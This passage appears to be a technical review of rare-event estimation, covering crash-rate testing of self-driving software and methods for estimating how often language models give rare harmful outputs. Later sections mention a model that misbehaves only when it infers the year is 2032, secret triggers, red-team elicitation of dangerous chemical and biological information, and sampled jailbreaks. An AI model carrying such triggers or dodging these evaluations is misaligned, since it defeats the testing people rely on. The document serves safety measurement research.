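The figure of 100,000 cross-entropy runs excludes the 500,000 used for learning (100 rounds of 5,000), so the method took 600,000 runs in total. With 600,000 plain runs, the standard error would be √(p/600,000). For p = 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, this is 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half the cross-entropy method's 0.89 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would also have been more accurate at the other three thresholds. For the two rarer events, each run from the learned proposal is more informative than a plain run, so with a large enough final sample, the cross-entropy method would match plain sampling's accuracy for the same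 total number of runs. This would take about 200,000 final runs at 0.15 seconds and 900,000 at 0.14. At 0.20 seconds, no final sample would be large enough, because each run from the proposal was slightly less informative than a plain one.

The main experiment, which tested a system that steers from camera images, needed fewer runs. It used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs for learning, followed by 50,000 for the estimate. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, the estimate was 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. If that probability is right, 70,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation would therefore need about 2.5 times as many runs as the cross-entropy method to reach the same standard error, even counting the runs used for learning. The cross-entropy method also did better at 0.23 and 0.24 seconds, but not at 0.25.

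But its estimates may be too low. At 0.24 seconds it gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ from plain sampling, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The camera-free system shows a gap of the same size at 0.19 seconds. Two such gaps among eight comparisons could be due to chance, especially since neighbouring thresholds share the same runs. We would also expect gaps like these if the proposal rarely sampled some kinds of danger.

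O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times P over road testing, where P is the number of processors. This figure is the gain from importance sampling multiplied by the speed of the simulator, which ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor.

The proposal boxed the test car in and made the cars behind it drive about 20% faster. Many of the resulting accidents were sideswipes, partly because the simulator scored each run by the time to collision, measured from the centre of the test car, and stopped the run on contact. A car is narrower than it is long, so the other car gets closer to the centre in a sideswipe than in a rear-end crash, and the sideswipe counts as more dangerous. Defining the score differently would have led the search to other accidents.

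### OpenPilot and neural bridge sampling

O'Kelly and Sinha later used methods that don't depend on fitting a simple proposal distribution to hundreds of inputs. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had covered more than 10 million miles on public highways. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and placed it among five other cars in varying weather, for at most ten seconds a run. A run failed if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

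Norden and colleagues first searched with adaptive multilevel splitting, which reduced the variance by up to ten times for the rarest events but did worse than plain sampling for events with probabilities above about 10⁻³. They then trained a normalising flow on the failures it had found. A normalising flow is a neural network that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one and can calculate their density, so it can serve as a proposal. Near-collisions within 0.1 seconds were about a thousand times as common under the flow as under plain sampling, and the variance of the estimate was about a hundred times smaller. Plain Monte Carlo received as many runs as the splitting and the flow together, so the comparison included the runs used for learning.

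About one run in 10,000 failed. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 200 metres in a ten-second run, so this is roughly one failure per 1,250 miles. The figure doesn't apply directly to cars on the road, because most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and the system is meant to work with an attentive driver.

Most of the failures occurred in rain or when low sun shone into the camera. In one run with sun glare, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not allow enough for this uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one ahead. Neither component had failed badly by itself, so testing each separately would have missed the problem.

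Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. Each intermediate distribution has a density proportional to

base density × exp(−β × d),

where d is the distance by which a run falls short of failure, or zero if it fails. At β = 0 this is the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches the base distribution restricted to failures. Unlike a hard level, the penalty has a slope, so the method can use the derivative of the score to push samples towards failure. The probability p is a product of ratios between the total masses of neighbouring distributions, multiplied by a final correction for runs that do not fail. Neural bridge sampling estimates each ratio by comparing both neighbours with a third distribution halfway between them, the "bridge". The error depends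 on how much the neighbours overlap, so a normalising flow reshapes each one into something close to a standard normal distribution before the comparison.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table gives the average squared relative error over ten trials, so 0.01 corresponds to a relative error of 10%. For the two racing programs, this figure includes only the variance.

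| Problem | p | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing in gusty wind | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing problem because the failure region is thin and sharply curved, which makes it hard for a random walk to explore. Splitting handled the rocket problem well even though that problem has 100 random inputs, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to how hard a search will be.

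The last two rows are for programs that steer a car around random tracks in a video game. Their average rewards were almost the same, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer was more than twice as likely to end with a reward below 150. The game provides no derivatives, so Sinha and colleagues estimated them from a statistical model fitted to earlier runs. The neural bridge's relative errors were about 35% to 50% for these two programs, compared with 10% for the rocket.

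### Training the surrounding traffic

The highway studies chose their random inputs before each run. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues instead let a neural network intervene while the cars were driving. Their base distribution came from large recordings of traffic in and around Ann Arbor. Every tenth of a second, the simulator draws one of 33 actions from this distribution for each surrounding car: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. A trip of a few minutes therefore contains thousands of random choices, and changing the probabilities of all of them would make the importance weights useless.

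Feng and colleagues intervened at only a few moments. At each step, a formula estimates the chance that the test car will crash within about a second. If the chance is negligible, all the traffic follows the base distribution. Otherwise, the formula identifies the most dangerous surrounding car and its most dangerous action, and the network sets the probability ε of that action. The car's other actions share the remaining 1 − ε in their usual proportions. An earlier paper from the same group, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), also intervened at only a few moments, but used hand-designed rules instead of the network.

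A run's weight is the product of one factor per step. Suppose a car would naturally cut in with probability 0.001, and the network raises this to 0.5. If the car cuts in, the weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If it does something else, the weight is multiplied by 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Steps where the network doesn't intervene have a factor of exactly 1, so the weights of long trips need not be more uneven than those of short ones.

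Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network, because crashes are so rare that almost all its data contain no useful signal. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments at which nothing the traffic does could change the outcome. For each action a in a situation s, a standard training algorithm adjusts the network in proportion to

q(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a | s),

where q is the expected reward after the action, π is the probability that the network gives it, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. If no action matters, q is the same for all of them. The average adjustment is then q × Σ π ∇ ln π = q × ∇ Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Such moments add random noise but on average teach the network nothing, and leaving them out does not bias the training.

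In a trial on a three-lane highway, the method discarded 99.3% of the time steps. Feng and colleagues prove that this removes about the same share of the noise if critical and uncritical steps are equally noisy, an assumption they consider realistic early in training. The network controlled the eight nearest cars and received a reward of 20 for each crash. It learned to cause crashes, but the same algorithm made no progress when it kept every time step.

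Measuring a crash rate needs a different reward, since the aim is an accurate estimate and not the largest number of crashes. The variance of the estimate depends on ∫ P²/Q over all crashing runs, where P is the natural probability of a run and Q its probability under the network. If the training runs come from a third distribution B, this integral is the average under B of

(P/Q) × (P/B), counting only runs that crash.

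The reward is minus this quantity for a crash and zero for a safe run. Every crash therefore brings a penalty, but the penalty is small if the network makes that crash likely. If the training data come from the network's own runs, the penalties can also shrink because the network stops producing a type of crash. The data then contain no crashes of that type to correct the network. Feng and colleagues observed this problem when a network trained on its own runs underestimated the crash rate. They solved it by keeping B fixed throughout training, with ε at 0.01.

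In each test, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. The crash probability per test was 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic and 3.2 × 10⁻³ in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times higher. Reaching a relative error of 18% took 91,000 tests on average in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, or 2,100 times as many. The reduction in tests is smaller than the increase in crash probability because the crashes are weighted unequally. The 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, but 30 equally weighted crashes would give the same accuracy.

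Other road simulations, including 25-kilometre highway trips and a busy German roundabout, gave ratios from about 900 to 2,400. The same trained traffic, without changes, was also about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic at testing a second driving model.

These ratios don't include the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. Each training iteration used 60,000 time steps. If all of these were critical steps, which make up about 0.2% of the driving, a single iteration needed around 27 million simulated steps, which is more driving than in all 91,000 tests combined. The training is much easier to justify if developers can reuse the trained traffic for many cars or software versions, as the result for the second driving model suggests they can.

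Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic to check for bias. The crash rate, types of crash and impact speeds agreed with the weighted results. But at a crash rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per test, these tests would include only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed an error in the less common types.

### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. One was a four-kilometre highway loop and the other an imitation town. All the other traffic was virtual. The simulator received the real car's position by radio, moved the virtual cars in response and sent their positions back with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The real car could brake and swerve to avoid the virtual cars, and crashing into one did no damage.

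The estimated crash rate reached a relative error of about 18% after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 in the town. Natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, so the acceleration was more than 10⁵, the largest reported. But this figure applies to a simpler traffic model. With the full model, the trained traffic would still have required about 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so the team replaced that model with modified versions of standard equations for following and overtaking. The difference between accelerations of 10³ and 10⁵ therefore comes from simplifying the traffic model rather than from testing on a track.

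The tests also bypassed much of the car's perception, because the simulator sent Autoware the positions of the virtual cars directly. The estimates therefore describe Autoware's planning and control, and would not include failures like OpenPilot's in low sun.

### Comparing the reported gains

The reported accelerations range from 2 to more than 100,000, but they measure different things.

| Study | Event | Probability per run | Reported gain | What the gain compares | Includes learning |
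|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Crash after a cut-in | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 11,700 | Road miles with simulated miles | No |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Time to collision below 0.14–0.25 s | 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³ | 2–20 | Dangerous runs in equal samples | No |
| Norden and colleagues | Time to collision below 0.1 s | 10⁻⁴ | About 100 | Variance for equal numbers of runs | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, simulation | Crash within 400 m | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,100 | Tests for equal accuracy | No |

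Some of the variation is real. Any method that works well on rare events looks better the rarer they are, because plain sampling does so badly on them. The number of probabilities a method has to change also matters. Zhao and colleagues changed the distributions of two variables and cut the simulation needed for crashes by a factor of about 70. O'Kelly and colleagues slightly changed the distributions of hundreds of variables and gained much less on events of similar rarity. Feng and colleagues' simulations contain even more random choices, but their network sets just one probability at a time, and only at critical moments.

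Each search also used a measure of how close danger was, which in the highway studies was the time to collision. Feng and colleagues' reward depends only on crashes, but the formula for short-term crash risk determines when the network acts and which car it uses. Some of the information about where failures lie was therefore available before training began.

### Errors in the traffic model

Any error in the base distribution carries over to all these estimates, and an error that is small for ordinary traffic can be large in the tail. In the example where a failure occurs when a normal variable exceeds 6, suppose the standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1. The failure is then 5.45 standard deviations from the mean and 25 times as likely. Reducing the sampling error from 18% to 10% makes little difference if the assumed spread of drivers' behaviour is wrong by a tenth.

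Driving simulators can be wrong by much more than that. Feng and colleagues could not use the standard drivers in SUMO, the traffic simulator their system uses, because its programmers designed them never to crash. The fitted models have weaknesses too. Zhao and colleagues assume that the other car keeps a constant speed while it changes lanes. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on recordings of people driving among other people, and people may drive differently around a driverless car. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather.

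The hill-climbing car shows how much a failure probability can depend on the assumed starting conditions. Other researchers had formally verified that its controller succeeds from every position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the failure probability rose from zero to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

O'Kelly and colleagues and Norden and colleagues reply that the search still finds dangerous situations when the base distribution is inaccurate. This is a good defence of the search as a way of finding faults, but a weaker defence of the ranking of those faults and no defence of the crash rate. For example, OpenPilot's planner should allow for uncertainty in the camera's output no matter how often drivers face low sun. But Norden and colleagues' model made failures in rain about twice as likely as failures in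 direct sunlight, and a different weather model could reverse that order.

Comparisons between two versions of the same software may be more reliable, because an error in the traffic model affects both. These comparisons can still mislead if a new version improves the car's response to something common in the model but rare on the road. Sinha and colleagues also suggest calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible base distributions and monitoring deployed cars for conditions the model did not include.

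### Use by developers and regulators

Regulators and safety-rating programmes have traditionally relied on other kinds of evidence. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, uses a fixed set of repeatable tests, but Zhao and colleagues point out that manufacturers can tune a car to pass them without making it safer in other situations. California publishes how often human safety drivers take over from automated cars. According to Feng and colleagues, many people use these reports to follow the industry's progress, although the reports may be biased, because hardly any other public figures can be used to compare companies. Companies have no common standard for when a driver should take over, so the rate depends on how cautious each company is as well as on the car.

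Norden and colleagues propose that developers run the search on every new software version, daily if necessary, and compare the result with the previous version's. This suits the method because the comparison needs no exact crash rate and the learned proposal can often be reused from one version to the next. Norden and colleagues still regard road testing as the gold standard and would use it to confirm the evidence from simulation. Michigan Engineering's (2023) account of the track experiments likewise presents dense reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make testing much cheaper.

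*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as evidence that learning-based searches can expose failures. It proposes guiding driving software with a risk field, which gives continuous feedback about danger, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has only sparse rewards.

A regulator would have to decide on the base distribution before setting a maximum simulated crash rate. Sinha and colleagues call on regulators and companies to standardise the operating conditions for each driving task. Without a common standard, a company could lower its reported crash rate by making the simulated drivers around its car more careful.

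## Rare outputs of small language models on random inputs

The crash-rate studies needed a base distribution of traffic, which nobody can specify exactly. The inputs to a language model are even harder to describe, because users can type anything. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided the problem by drawing random inputs from distributions they defined themselves. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems safe. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce the worst behaviour of AI systems. A harmful output that is extremely rare on one set of inputs may become common when the inputs change.

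A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. In Wu and Hilton's task, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness is in the input. They choose a target token, such as "tree", and ask how often the model outputs it. The target token is harmless and stands in for a harmful output.

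The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each of the eight input distributions draws the token at each position independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another English words and another Spanish text. Independent draws produce inputs very unlike real text, but they make the probability of any input easy to calculate, and importance sampling requires that probability.

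To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and kept target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷, the error falls to 5%. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. That many plain random samples would produce the target 0.66 times on average at a probability of 10⁻⁵, and 0.00007 times at 10⁻⁹.

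### Searching over token sequences

Both of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers use gradients. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The gradient of the target's logit with respect to those numbers roughly predicts how much replacing the token with a different one would raise the logit.

The simpler sampler changes the probabilities separately at each position. It averages the predicted effect s of each token over many inputs and gives the token a new probability proportional to

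original probability × exp(s/T).

A low temperature T concentrates the proposal on the most promising tokens, and a high T keeps it close to the base distribution. Like the cross-entropy method's proposal for the random network, this proposal treats its inputs as independent, so it cannot favour two tokens that produce the target only together.

The second sampler can favour combinations of tokens. It uses Metropolis–Hastings, a version of the Metropolis algorithm that also corrects for uneven choices of candidates. Each step uses the gradient to pick a promising replacement for a token, then accepts or rejects the changed sequence. In the long run, the sampler visits each sequence in proportion to its original probability times exp(logit/T), where the logit is that of the target. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that the replacement step comes from greedy coordinate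 gradient, a method for optimising a prompt one token at a time. A drawback is that the sampler must estimate an unknown constant in the sequences' probabilities before it can calculate the weights.

### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, runs random inputs through the model, records the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the model computes its logits, and fits a probability distribution to them. It doesn't look for an input that produces the target. The simplest version fits a normal distribution, which, according to Hilton, described the tails poorly.

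Their best version, quadratic logit decomposition, assumes less. It first rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then splits each one into a part a, along a direction that favours the target, and a remainder b. It combines every a with every b, which turns n activations into n² combinations (4.3 billion from 65,536 activations), and computes the share in which the target has the highest logit. It doesn't have to check each combination, because for a given b, the values of a that give the target the highest logit form a single interval. It sorts the values of a once and, for each b, looks up how many fall inside that interval.

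Suppose the target wins only if a is unusually large and b is unusually favourable, and each happens once in 30,000 inputs. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 900 million inputs, so a sample of 65,536 will almost certainly not contain a success. But it will contain about two large values of a and two favourable values of b. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which four or five are successes, which is about the right probability.

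The estimate relies entirely on the assumption that a and b are independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and if large values of a never occurred with favourable values of b, the true probability would be zero, but the estimate would stay at 10⁻⁹ even with more samples.

### Results and the loss behind them

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, this is

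p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error has the same effect at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates raise the loss more than overestimates do. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which mattered because the importance samplers often found no input that produced the rarest targets and then returned exactly zero.

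Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b and fitted a, b and c to the true probabilities, leaving out the token under test. A method that always returned zero would then have the same loss as the best constant guess. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that loss is about 2.4, which is also the loss for an estimate five times too low.

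Both importance samplers did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than plain sampling and the normal fit. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who refers to ARC's programme as "our agenda" calls this a negative result, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The commenter adds that these were only first experiments.

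The adjustment makes the result harder to interpret. It can remove a consistent bias, such as estimates that are always ten times too high, and it replaces estimates of zero with reasonable values. Someone estimating an unknown probability would have no true values to fit the adjustment to.

### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton argue that it cannot solve the problem they care about. Its estimate is above zero only if the sampler has found at least one failure, so getting a useful estimate is at least as hard as adversarial search, which looks for any input that causes the failure. Training a model to lower the estimate would add little to adversarial training, in which developers search for such inputs and train the model to handle them correctly.

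The probability of some failures is easy to estimate even though nobody can find an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives 256 zeros, but the bits behave like coin tosses, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of that output is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Hilton gives a more practical example of a model that behaves well until it infers from its inputs that the year is 2032. A tester who forges newspaper articles from 2032 may get some detail wrong, and a capable model might detect the mistake. An estimator that doesn't need an example of an input that triggers the failure would let the tester randomise the doubtful details, such as the president's name. If the model makes three separate checks and misbehaves when all three succeed, the estimator could detect this from the model's internal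 structure, even if nobody knows of an input that passes all three.

The tester still has to think of a distribution that includes the trigger. When an audience member raised this, Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty. Quadratic logit decomposition is also far from being such an estimator. It uses only the last hidden layer and recombines activations from ordinary inputs, so a mechanism that none of those inputs set off would probably not show up in the activations.

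ARC has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which lack a transformer's attention mechanism, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs, along with higher-order quantities that measure departures from a normal distribution, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs.

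For networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, they prove that the algorithm needs less computation than plain sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the target error is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256 and a more common activation function, the algorithm was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and Hilton says an estimator of this kind would have to find and use that structure.

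### Splitting inside the network

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to the activations of Wu and Hilton's trained models. Splitting requires small changes to a run, which are hard to make in text because replacing one token can change the run completely. Activations are continuous, so a random walk can move through them in small steps. The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the target becomes the top-ranked token when the score reaches zero.

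Parulekar and Liu recorded the activations from 65,536 random inputs, rescaled them and fitted a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution, to each of the 512 coordinates. They treated the coordinates as independent. The method then works much like subset simulation, using 2,000 activations and keeping the best 40% at each level. The random walk takes 900 steps per level and follows the fitted distribution because the true distribution of the activations has no known formula.

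Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 41 million evaluations of the score. Each evaluation repeats only the last step of the model, but the method still took three to seven times as long as the importance samplers and 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition.

Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a family of loss functions that give zero estimates a large but finite penalty. One setting penalizes overestimates and underestimates almost equally, with a loss of about 2√m + 2/√m − 4 for an error by a factor of m. Another is the Itakura–Saito loss with a small correction for zeros. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions.

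| Method | Symmetric loss: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Underestimates penalised: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token reweighting | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

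With the symmetric loss, splitting did best for the 1- and 4-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the 2-layer model. With the loss that penalises underestimates more heavily, the order of these two methods reversed at every size. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. The second loss is 94 for an estimate 100 times too low, but only 3.6 for one 100 times too high.

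The importance samplers came last under both losses, although they had beaten quadratic logit decomposition in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Without the adjustment, their estimates of zero produce large losses. The symmetric loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 330 if it is 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results. Token reweighting got worse with model depth while the walk improved slightly, as we would expect if deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens.

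None of these losses is good in absolute terms. All the true probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. The symmetric loss for this guess would be at most 16.2 on any token, less than splitting's best average. Always guessing 10⁻⁵ would give at most 8.2 under the other loss, far less than any method's average for the 2- and 4-layer models. Parulekar and Liu do not make this comparison, but it follows from their formulas. A constant guess gives no information about how tokens differ, and a real user would not know the range in advance. Still, the methods make some errors large enough to outweigh their accurate estimates.

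Splitting was most useful for the rarest tokens. For the 4-layer model, its symmetric loss was 19 on tokens with probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 95 for quadratic logit decomposition. On tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, quadratic logit decomposition did better, with a loss of 10 compared with 31 for splitting. The reference values are noisiest for the rarest tokens, but splitting also did better at all three model sizes in a middle range of probabilities, where the reference values' error is at most 14%.

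### What the fitted distribution gets wrong

Splitting estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from its probability on real inputs. Parulekar and Liu tested how much this matters on the 2-layer model, using 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low when the fitted distribution was normal, compared with 8% for the Student-t distribution used in the main experiments. The choice made much less difference on the other two input distributions.

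Assuming that the coordinates are independent may also make the estimates worse. A version in which all coordinates tend to be extreme together had no such severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs. This is weak evidence, though, because the difference is only one token out of 12 (8%).

Repeating the calculation doesn't expose these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran it five times for each of 264 tokens, the estimates for any one token were usually close together, even when they were far from the true value. At most 1.2% of the variance in the errors came from differences between runs. The random walk also seemed to explore each level well, so longer runs would probably not help. Errors can also arise because the walk may find an activation that no sequence of tokens produces. The method can therefore report a failure that no input would cause, whereas an importance sampler always finds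 an input that causes the failure it reports.

### Forecasting from sampled queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, estimated rare failures of full-sized models without searching for them. Anthropic describes the aim as forecasting rare behaviour from the few instances observed before a model's release.

For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a particular harmful output in response. This probability is rarely exactly zero, even for queries that the model almost always refuses, so if 1,000 queries all fail to produce the output, they can still measure how likely each one was to produce it. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries from the same source.

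The forecast transforms each elicitation probability p into ψ = −ln(−ln p). If Q(n) is the value of ψ that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

It fits a and b to the ten highest values in the sample and extends the line. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. Then −ln p falls from 18.4 to 13.8, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 7.8, so the best of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

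Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the harmful output. These sets were up to 900 times as large as the samples. In most tests, the harmful output was one specific sentence, whose probability the model can calculate without generating any text.

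The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Fitting a simple distribution to the whole sample instead of its tail gave an average error of 2.4 orders. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simple forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts give false reassurance. With samples of 1,000, the average error of the tail forecasts fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 responses to each query and counted those containing a key word from the instructions. The average error in that experiment was 0.17 orders.

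Extrapolation assumes that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the sample. Extreme value theory gives some support for this, because under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws tends toward one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the ten highest values in a sample of 1,000 already follow this pattern. If one query in a million contains a secret trigger that makes the harmful output certain, those ten values won't show it. A search doesn't depend on a smooth tail, and any failure it finds is real. Jones and colleagues point out that such a failure may still be too rare to matter, and that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place or stopping at a local optimum.

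The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and that users don't learn from earlier attempts. An attacker who revises each query after seeing the last response is running a directed search, which can reach further into the tail than the forecast allows for.

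## Rare responses of a language model to a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always output the top-ranked token, so only the input was random. Deployed models usually sample each token from the probabilities they assign, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Here the prompt is fixed, and p is the probability that a response to it counts as a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ would appear thousands of times a day.

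Testing one response per prompt can miss rare harmful responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open chat models with safety training on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the top-ranked token. When 10,000 of its responses to each request were sampled at random, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and with this many responses, even rare errors could inflate that figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests even if the model never complied.

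### Long products and yes-or-no events

GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can therefore write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses. The random shaking of a building has far more possible values but is easier to search, because the inputs are independent and a small change in them makes a small change in the building's motion. In text, replacing one word changes the probabilities of all the words after it, so a good proposal has to adjust this whole chain of probabilities together.

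The importance weight is also a product, with one factor for each token, so a proposal that is only slightly wrong at each token is useless for a long response. Suppose the logarithms of the factors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean square of the weights, divided by the square of their mean, is then about 2.5 for a response of 10 tokens, 90 for 50 tokens and more than 10¹⁹ for 500.

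The third difficulty is that many failures have no natural score for how close a run came to failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. Scoring each run 1 if the agent deletes the data and 0 if it doesn't gives every harmless run the same score, so a search that relies on this score can do no better than guessing.

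### Why the ideal score already contains the answer

The best possible score for an unfinished response is the probability that it will end in failure, given the text so far. Call this h(text). For a finished response, h is 1 or 0. Before that, it is an average over the possible next tokens u:

h(text) = Σ P(u | text) × h(text followed by u).

Anyone who knew h could build the ideal proposal one token at a time, by giving each next token the probability

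P(u | text) × h(text followed by u) / h(text).

Over a whole response, the intermediate values of h cancel. A failing response's probability under the proposal is therefore its original probability divided by h(empty text), and its weight is exactly h(empty text). Suppose a response fails exactly when it starts with token A, which has probability 0.001, and continues with token B, which has probability 0.001 after A. Then h is 10⁻⁶ at the start, 0.001 after A and zero after any other first token. Under the proposal, A has probability 0.001 × 0.001/10⁻⁶ = 1, and B then also has probability 1.

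Calculating the ideal score h includes solving the original problem, as Yang and colleagues point out, because h(empty text) is p. Calculating h exactly requires a sum over every possible continuation. Learning it from examples is no easier, because only about one in every 1/p ordinary responses is a failure. Liu and colleagues, who call h the prefix value function, also consider it generally intractable.

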